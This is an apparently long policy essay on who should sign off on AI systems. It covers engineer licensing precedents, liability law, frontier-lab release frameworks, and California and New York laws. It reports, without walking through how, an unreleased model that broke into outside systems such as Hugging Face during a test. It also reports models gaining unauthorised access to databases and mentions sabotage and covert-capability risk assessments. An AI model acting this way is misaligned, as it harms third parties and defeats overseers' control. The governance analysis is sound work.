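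Good records and independent calculations can make the checking easier. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models direct conventional engineering software. The system designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The foundation needs 8.1% less steel than an existing design that took more than 200 people two years to develop. The China Classification Society, which checks marine structures, asked three rounds of questions before approving the concept. The system had logged every step, so the team could trace each question to the calculation behind it. The approval doesn't cover the detailed design or the construction.

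An engineer could take responsible charge of a foundation like this without having drawn any of it, but would have to set the requirements, choose the storms and loads to test, and rerun the critical calculations on software that the AI didn't control. For a trained model, the equivalent is to decide what the model must do, choose the tests, have people who didn't build the model run them, and stop the release if the results are poor. An engineer who sees the work only when it is finished isn't in responsible charge, whether a person or an AI produced it. Architects' regulators may also revise their rules, as they plan to reassess what "responsible control" involves when architects use AI, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

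### Liability without a signature

An injured patient can sue even if nobody signed anything. The patient would usually claim negligence and would have to show that the hospital or a company fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. When several companies contributed to an AI system, it can be very hard to prove which one was careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation for products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a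 court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

If the triage assistant underrated the urgency of an 85-year-old's case and the patient then had a heart attack, the patient could claim against the triage company as the manufacturer. The model company could also be liable if the model itself was defective, since the directive covers components. If both were liable, the patient could recover the full amount from either, and the companies would have to settle their shares between themselves. A court would have to decide whether missing 10% of urgent cases among the over-80s made the assistant defective. The directive generally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with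 the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail here because the triage company had the results by age in its files. The hospital didn't make the assistant, so a claim against it would normally depend on national negligence law.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, stops companies from avoiding liability by citing an AI agent's autonomy. That is right about compensation, because the patient no longer has to work out which of the many people involved was careless. But the company may treat the payments, or the insurance premiums, as a cost of doing business. Product liability also applies only after someone has suffered harm, whereas Missouri could have revoked Gillum's licence before the walkways collapsed.

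## Licensed engineers as the signers

AI engineers don't need a licence, so a hospital that wants a licensed expert to sign off on its triage assistant may struggle to find one. Some lawyers, engineers and computer scientists want AI engineers to be licensed. The closest precedent is an attempt to license software engineers, which began in Texas in 1998 and attracted very few of them.

### The software engineering precedent

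Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for licence holders since 1937. In June 1998 its licensing board recognised software engineering as a speciality. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip both of the usual exams, although the board then examined their records more closely. Only 44 people held a current licence in the speciality in May 2002, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, a Communications of the ACM article by Donald Bagert, who had advised the board.

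Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, computer scientists at Rice University in Houston, had worried that licensing would force universities to standardise their courses. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, they report that licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative" in its first four years. No student had asked them about it. They did, however, rename their software engineering course "software construction".

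The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing early on. Its council called the idea premature and ineffective in May 1999, and a year later the ACM left a joint committee with another society because the committee had begun to focus on helping Texas with licensing. Communications of the ACM gives two reasons. Software engineers would have had to sit the general engineering exam, which covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also have taken a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought the field knew too little to promise that.

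Nancy Leveson, who studied the boiler explosions, chaired an ACM task force on licensing software engineers with John Knight. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, their report in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a gap in the law that matters more than the content of the exam. Nearly all states let people who work for a company or the federal government practise engineering without a licence. A structural engineer needs one to seal drawings for a building permit, but most safety-critical software comes from exempt employees. Regulators approve aircraft and pacemakers, including their software, but don't require a licensed engineer to sign for the code. A licensing law would therefore have missed nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, who more often work for manufacturers.

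David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensing advocate, saw the same gap but thought legislators should close it. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Communications of the ACM), he reports that Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002. Few had trained in computer science, and the law didn't make clear when a project needed one of them. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, argues that a profession needs "demand-side legislation", which reserves certain work for licence holders. Virginia's rule that an office building needs sealed drawings is an example. He considers any progress on licensing without such laws "almost inconsequential".

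Parnas argues for licensing because customers can't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one, and bad software can kill. He cites the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which investigators linked to the design of its flight software. He thinks many failures come from ignoring simple design principles that some programmers have never heard of. He would test what engineers can do rather than what they know, because much of that knowledge is tied to particular tools and goes out of date within a few years.

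The United States introduced a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, after NSPE and three partners campaigned for one. Supporters expected ten states to require a licence for work on some software that affected public safety. But only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the software exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. An NCEES director told NSPE that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" if state boards aren't regulating the profession.

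Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, concludes from this history that licensing AI developers is unpromising. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, sees the appeal of licensing but doubts it is feasible. However, the licence for software engineers was optional for most of the people it was meant for, so its failure shows little about how a compulsory one would work. The failure does suggest that an AI licence would fail in the same way if company employees remained exempt, because companies build nearly all the most capable models.

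### Sharma's proposal

Sharma would require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. The first step is education. Many universities already teach similar AI courses, but few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma's proposed AI degree would include these subjects, along with courses from other disciplines.

Congress would then create a federal licensing body, as it has for pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors, so that engineers wouldn't need a separate licence in each state. The body would include members of the public as well as engineers, and would set the qualifications and tests for applicants. Sharma wants the public represented partly because AI companies find it hard to predict which limits people want on their products.

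The body would also define AI engineering. Sharma is sure it includes training a model but leaves open whether it includes compiling the data or testing the result. The body could create several grades of licence, or later let unlicensed people do simpler work, as dental hygienists now do some jobs that only dentists used to do. Research and open-source work would need no licence, on the grounds that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

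Many of the Covid models that Sharma uses to show the need for licensing were research projects, so Sharma's rule would have exempted their developers until someone turned a model into a commercial product. A hospital could have used a research group's free model on patients without involving a licensed engineer. The exemption would be safer if it ended whenever someone used the system on the public, whether or not anyone sold it.

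Next, the profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. One edition took six years, as thousands of experts reviewed the research, tested draft criteria in practice and took public comments. The process is impressive, but six years is a long time in AI, and Sharma wants the standards to be "prescriptive", the kind that goes out of date fastest.

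An engineer who broke the standards could face a fine, extra training, restrictions on their work or the loss of their licence. Colleagues and members of the public could file complaints. Sharma admits that medical boards are often short of money and lenient towards doctors, and suggests funding the AI body properly, opening its proceedings to the public and giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

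People harmed by an AI system could sue the engineer who signed off on it for malpractice. Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, predicts that employers would pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Standards that required engineers to record their decisions would help an injured person find out what went wrong.

The ACM task force had worried about insurance too. It noted that premiums in some professions were as high as $50,000 a year, even for a person with a good record. A large AI company could easily pay that for each engineer, but a start-up with ten engineers would have to pay $500,000 a year. The task force also feared that insurers and juries would end up deciding what counts as good engineering, and that an engineer might then have to choose between the safest design and the one easiest to defend in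 court.

### Whether courts should defer to AI engineers

Malpractice law gives professionals some protection as well as exposing them to liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find a whole industry's practice careless, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper* with tugboats that lacked radios, but a malpractice jury normally asks only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession. Under the malpractice rule, the tug owner would probably have won.

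Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that an occupation should get this treatment only if it meets three conditions:

1. The work depends on judgement because the science is uncertain.
2. Bad outcomes are unavoidable even when practitioners are competent.
3. Society needs the service despite those outcomes.

Surgery meets all three. Some patients die no matter how good the surgeon is, and a jury that sees only the death may blame the surgeon unfairly.

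Choi thinks AI work meets the second condition and, for now, the first. Developers choose a model's initial settings largely by copying what has worked before, without a good theory of why. But much of the remaining work is routine, and errors are easier to count than in conventional software, so experts may come to agree on enough of it for ordinary negligence law to apply. Choi doubts the third condition most, because in 2024 society did not depend on AI as it does on medicine. Until it does, Choi would hold developers strictly liable, as US law did with early aviation, so that they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

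Sharma reads Choi as doubting that AI is ready for a professional standard because the field is young and lacks agreed practices. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since a licensing body would make engineers pool what they know and turn it into rules. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to wait for consensus, but it doesn't fully address Choi's argument. Choi treats unsettled science as a reason to defer to professionals, but questions whether AI services are essential enough to deserve that deference. That doubt is weaker now because many more people and businesses rely on AI than in 2024. Still, a hospital that would struggle without AI in general could probably manage without any particular triage assistant.

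The lack of settled customs is also a problem because malpractice law accepts minority schools of thought as well as the majority view. In a field where practices vary widely, a defendant can often find an expert to support what they did. If most companies selling triage assistants didn't report their results by age, a jury that had to follow custom could not call the omission careless, even if it hid a 10% miss rate among patients over 80. Before courts began deferring to its standards, Sharma's licensing body would have to make them better than the industry's current habits.

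The two also disagree about whether a licence matters to the courts. Sharma says that judges won't apply a professional standard to an unlicensed occupation, and cites a 1992 case in which a federal court said that higher standards set by a profession and its licensing rules justify malpractice suits. Choi replies that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts developed malpractice law when medicine had little prestige and few formal requirements. Sharma seems right about what US courts are likely to do, but Choi better explains why courts should defer to some occupations and not others.

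Legislators could license engineers and discipline the careless ones while holding the company strictly liable for injuries, much as the EU's new product liability rules do. An injured patient's claim would then not depend on what other engineers usually do, and a careless engineer could still lose their licence.

### Licensing only the person who signs

The ACM task force asked who in software would need a licence, and listed designers, coders, testers, project managers and people who build spreadsheets. The question is harder for AI, because a doctor who writes a page of instructions for a general-purpose model may have created a triage assistant without training anything. A licensing rule that covered only people who train models would leave out that doctor, while a rule that covered everyone who builds an AI system might include a teacher who sets up a chatbot to mark homework.

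NSPE says people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It mentions energy, water, healthcare, transport and infrastructure, and wants upgrades held to the same standard of care as the original launch. This rule would exempt the teacher but probably not the doctor. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who might gain work from such a rule, but its focus on public safety is sensible and follows the reasoning behind existing engineering licences.

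NSPE's position is less clear about what the licence should test. In most states an engineering licence doesn't name a speciality, and engineers must judge for themselves which work they are competent to do. If states added AI to this system without changing it, a bridge designer could lawfully sign off on a tumour detector and face discipline only if the board later decided that the job was beyond them. NSPE also doesn't address the exemption for company employees, which states would have to remove for its policy to work.

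Researchers at University College Dublin suggest a more selective approach. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposes a new regulated profession, the "AI Architect", whose members would certify AI systems the way chartered civil engineers certify structures. Under the version in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023), the law would require an AI Architect to sign off on certain systems and oversee later substantial changes. Others who worked on the system would need no licence.

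| Proposal | Who needs a licence | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Everyone doing "AI engineering", as the licensing body defines it | Commercial products |
| NSPE | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee the system | Those with a direct impact on public safety |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The AI Architect who signs | Those named in legislation |

Construction already works like the Irish proposal. Dozens of people may contribute to a set of drawings, but only the engineer who takes responsibility for them needs a licence. For AI, this approach avoids most of the argument about who counts as an AI engineer, because the law only has to specify which systems need a signature. The signer must still know enough about everyone else's work to judge it, so a large system may need several signers, including one responsible for how the parts fit together.

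NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must have insurance against claims for professional mistakes, and that all 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights. AI systems can threaten all three, which is a fair reason to regulate the people who sign off on them but doesn't show that those people should be engineers.

The researchers would begin with public procurement. A government could refuse to buy an AI system unless an AI Architect had signed for it, and later extend the requirement to other sectors. Companies would then have a commercial reason to employ AI Architects before the law required it. The software exam never had such a source of demand. A gradual start would also let officials compare signed projects with similar unsigned ones, which would be useful because nobody yet knows whether the signature would prevent harm.

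### What licensing does to quality and price

Licensing can protect existing licence holders. Sharma accepts this and notes that, in the United States, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Boards run by practitioners have an interest in keeping competitors out. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, after it had tried to stop non-dentists, who charged less, from whitening teeth.

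Economists have studied whether licensing gets customers better work. In a 2000 study, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the dental health of 464 new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter or looser rules for licensing dentists. Recruits from the stricter states didn't have healthier teeth, but moving to the strictest kind of licensing was associated with an increase of about 11% in dental prices. The recruits were young and fairly healthy, so the study could have missed benefits for older patients with more serious problems.

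Kleiner and other colleagues later used insurance claims to study nurse practitioners, who can work more independently of doctors in some US states than in others. In a 2016 paper, they found that tighter restrictions raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the restrictions affected infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. Both are crude measures of check-up quality, but a large difference in safety would probably have shown up in them.

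However, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 6% to 7%. American states and cities began to require the licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the researchers could compare death rates before and after each change with those in places that had not changed their rules.

Setting a basic minimum seems to do more good than raising a standard that is already high, which would reconcile these results. The dentists and nurses in the first two studies were all licensed already, and the rules differed only in how strict they were. The midwifery laws introduced a licence where there had been none, at a time when some midwives had no formal training and simple hygiene could save lives.

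AI engineering has no licence, and the Covid models show that basic errors can be common, so the midwives may be the better comparison. A modest licence that tested whether people could design a sound trial might prevent a good deal of harm. The evidence for requiring a long degree and then years of supervised work is much weaker, and this requirement would also exclude many capable people, since AI engineers often trained in fields such as physics or mathematics.

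All of these studies concern services that people buy for themselves. A patient chooses a dentist but has no say over the engineers behind a triage assistant, so the argument that customers can't judge quality is stronger for AI. But the hospital buying the assistant can hire its own experts, which most dental patients can't do. Licensing would probably help most where the buyer is small or isn't the one at risk.

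Sharma thinks licensing engineers would be better for competition than licensing companies or products, because the largest firms could best afford to comply with company or product licences, whereas a licensed engineer can leave and start a rival. That advantage depends on there being enough licence holders for small companies to hire, since the biggest companies will outbid everyone else if there is a shortage. Texas's experience route suggests a partial remedy, because a board that assessed people on their past work could license current engineers quickly.

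### Borders and work done by AI

US engineers generally need a licence in every state where they practise. In 2001 most states charged $80 to $200 a year, so an engineer whose software served all 50 could have paid $4,000 to $10,000 a year, plus the cost of meeting each state's requirements. A federal licence would solve this within the United States. In Canada, every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work under its own law.

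A federal licence requirement wouldn't reach engineers abroad, and no US board could discipline them, even though an American hospital can download their model. The law could require a US licence holder to sign before anyone used the model on patients. That person wouldn't have had responsible charge of the training, so they could honestly vouch only for the tests they had run and the use they had approved. If they couldn't get enough evidence from the foreign developer, they would have to refuse to sign.

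Countries could also recognise each other's licences. Texas created its experience route to help Canadian and Mexican engineers work there under a trade agreement. In the EU, some regulators must tell their counterparts in other member states when they restrict or ban a professional. AI would need a similar warning system, since an engineer who lost a licence in one country could otherwise keep signing for the same products from another.

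Even before AI could write most of the code, code was a small part of building a model, as Choi points out, because the result depends mainly on the data and a few initial settings. A licensed engineer who signs off on a model therefore needs to judge whether the data suit the task and whether the tests support the claims made for the result. The engineer still has to make these judgments as people write a falling share of the code, and even when an AI agent writes all of it.

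An exam for such a person should be quite different from the old software exam. The ACM task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill in building safe software, and it noted that examiners used them because failed candidates had challenged marks that depended on opinion. Updating an exam also took about three years. A licensing body could instead give candidates the file for a fictional medical model with hidden faults, such as a comparison group of children when the patients were adults, or a test set too small to support the claimed error rate. Examiners could write new files every year and mark candidates on the number of faults they found, which would leave little room for dispute.

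A licence would still need to expire. When the task force reported, most states issued engineering licences for life, and the task force worried about this even for conventional software. Someone who qualified as an AI engineer in 2022 and learned nothing afterwards would be a poor judge of a system of agents in 2026. Continuing education can become a formality, so it would be better to give signers a new practical test every two or three years.

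### An oath is not a licence

Some people want AI engineers to take an oath like the one associated with doctors. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, to be open about their training data, to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks, and not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed".

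An oath is a personal promise, while a licence is a legal permission that a board can refuse or take away. The oath from Suskind, a surgeon, includes no exam and no penalty for breaking it. An engineer could refuse the oath, or take it and ignore it, and keep working. Medicine doesn't rely on its oath either. Most medical schools today don't require graduates to recite the Hippocratic oath (D'Agostino, 2022, *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*), but doctors in every US state need a licence.

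Reading a code of ethics may not change what people decide. Hadley describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked students and professionals to respond to 11 ethical dilemmas in software. Those who had reviewed the ACM's code of ethics beforehand responded no differently. The result may not fully apply to oaths, because taking an oath in front of one's family is more memorable than reading a code. D'Agostino quotes supporters who think an oath would at least express what the field expects of its members.

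The wording is also hard to apply. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy. An engineer who took the promise about reversible tools literally could never work on a published model, though many engineers think publishing models does more good than harm. A licensing board would have to settle such questions in written rules that engineers could read in advance and challenge on appeal.

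### Refusing an employer

An engineer who refuses to sign could lose their job. Sharma expects a licence to help, because the engineer could point to standards that the company didn't write, and a company that forced an employee to break them would risk liability. Hospitals work somewhat like this. Administrators set the budget, but doctors can object that a cut would force them to commit malpractice.

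NiFhaolain and colleagues want the law to explicitly protect AI Architects. An architect's professional duties would take priority over the employer's instructions, and dismissing an architect for carrying them out could count as wrongful dismissal. The paper compares the role to that of an in-house lawyer, who must put the public interest first when it conflicts with the company's. This protection would matter a great deal in the United States, where many employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. Parnas expects some employers to resist licensing because people are easier to manage if they think their only job is to please the boss.

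Protecting engineers from dismissal doesn't stop a company from asking another engineer to sign. Suppose a company employs 20 licensed engineers and each has a 10% chance of approving a doubtful release. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the company has an 88% chance of finding someone who will sign. It may not need to ask many, because managers soon learn who is most likely to approve. Even if every engineer acted honestly, the signature would mean very little.

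A licensing body could reduce this problem by requiring engineers to record every refusal and the reasons for it. Anyone asked to sign afterwards would have to read the record and explain in writing why they disagreed. The company would have to send both documents to the licensing body, which could investigate any product that had needed several attempts to get a signature. The rule would be a small burden on honest companies and would make a second signature much riskier for the engineer who gave it.

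Even when nobody can dismiss or bypass the engineer, executives set the budget and the release date, so they decide how many testers to hire and how long to give them. An engineer given three days to review a frontier model can refuse to sign but can't order the three months of testing that would show whether the refusal was justified.

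## Company officers and boards as the signers

The company's executives are the people who could order those three months of testing. They also decide whether to release the model afterwards, so one option is to make them answer personally for that decision.

Frontier developers describe how they decide whether to sign off on a model in their frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that the company tests for, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the protections it plans to add if a model has those abilities.

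### Who approves a release

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Judging by the versions published in 2025, Google DeepMind last made a major revision to its Frontier Safety Framework in September of that year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff experts | Staff experts | Staff experts |
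| Advises | Other staff and, usually, outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or the CEO's delegate | An unnamed governance body |
| Can overrule | Board and Trust must approve in one case | Board | Not specified |
| Publishes | Risk Report every three to six months | Test results and reasons with each major release | Model card, with a longer report for some models |

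Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. Once the officer and the CEO have approved a Risk Report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

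Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims about the danger that a model will sabotage important work, and supports several of them with smaller claims. One of the eight is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment is about whether such models are trustworthy.

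At OpenAI, staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose different conditions. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release.

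Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case for any model that reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels". The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body at the company finds the case adequate. A version from February 2025 named three councils that might review the company's plans, but an outsider can't tell from it who sits on them or whether one person makes the final decision. Google has also been late to publish at times. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental.

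### Competence, access, refusal and consequences

All three companies employ people competent to judge a frontier model, and their executives can demand any test result. Directors have less access. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in 2022. Anthropic now promises to send its board each Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, so directors can see where staff disagreed, though usually after the decision. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for executives to hide a bad result.

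The power to refuse is less satisfactory, because the people who study the evidence most closely generally don't have it. OpenAI's advisers can only recommend. Anthropic's officer decides jointly with the CEO, but its policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. The company promises protection from retaliation to staff who report breaches of the policy, but the policy contains no similar promise to an officer who refuses to approve a model.

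A board can have the formal power to block a release and still be forced to back down. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute wasn't mainly about a release, but any director considering blocking one will remember it.

The weakest part of company sign-off is the consequences for signers. No executive holds a licence that a regulator could revoke for a careless approval, and the company can change rules that it might otherwise break. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

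The February version dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. They still think the company is largely "grading its own homework", and suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level.

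OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest threshold. The rating means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. This put OpenAI in the position of a building owner who writes the code, seals the drawings and issues the permit. It had set the threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it, and it also had to decide which safeguards would be enough and whether Astra had them.

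### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this into law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. Those companies must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, and large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

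The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from the company for each violation, but the law doesn't require any named person to approve a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 binds a company to a document that the company writes, but the company may also have a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate compliance framework for the California law. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May, and notes that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy may not have broken SB 53, although the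 law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Even a binding text can be hard to enforce when its author also interprets it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before large-scale internal use of such a model. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not in the list of required safeguards, so both readings are possible, and there was no equivalent of a building official to settle the dispute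 before the model was used.

The state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Whistleblowers are a weaker source than they might have been because late amendments narrowed whom the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The main protections now cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify.

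An incident in the summer of 2026 exposed another gap in SB 53. During an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law didn't cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. For example, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake.

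The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reviewed SB 53 in November. Its report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), finds that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had been documented within a year, including models gaining unauthorised access to databases. The report supports the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims. But it concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

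This is mostly a guide to implementing the law, so it provides little evidence on whether SB 53 has changed any decision to release a model. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports. These moves show how few people know this field without ties to the companies or their regulators, but they don't discredit the report.

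New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with the laws of California and Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The bill New York legislators originally passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that ban, so executives will have to disclose how they make release decisions, but the decisions remain theirs.

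### The White House commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House at the end of September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, outside audits and a review by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

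Stan (2026) reports the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

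An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. For sign-off, the board committee is the most useful part of the plan because its members would not report to the chief executive. But the committee would meet to review compliance, which is much less than voting on each release.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company has kept even the simplest of these promises. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't agree on whether a team exists, they will struggle to judge whether it has enough staff or authority.

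### Executives who certify the accounts

Financial regulators have more experience of holding executives personally responsible. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must now certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls used to produce it. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

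The law soon had an effect at HealthSouth, an American hospital company that had inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Weston Smith, the finance chief, balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002 but eventually signed. The following March he went to the authorities, and the fraud came out. Smith pleaded guilty. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, was the first person to stand trial under the new certification rule. He said that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Having to sign had frightened Smith, who knew the details, but proving what Scrushy knew was much harder.

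Research on a larger number of companies suggests that executives changed their methods. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better until 2002. After that they did so less, but made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions are harder for an auditor to object to and can do the company more harm. The study can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the rest of the act or the publicity around Enron.

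An AI executive who had to certify test results might respond similarly, by choosing easier tests or by using a risky model inside the company without releasing it. A certificate should cover how the company chose its tests. It should also apply to internal use, since the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

### Executives who answer for part of a bank

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. A written statement sets out which part of the business they answer for, so their responsibility doesn't depend on signing each report. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that the manager knew about the breach.

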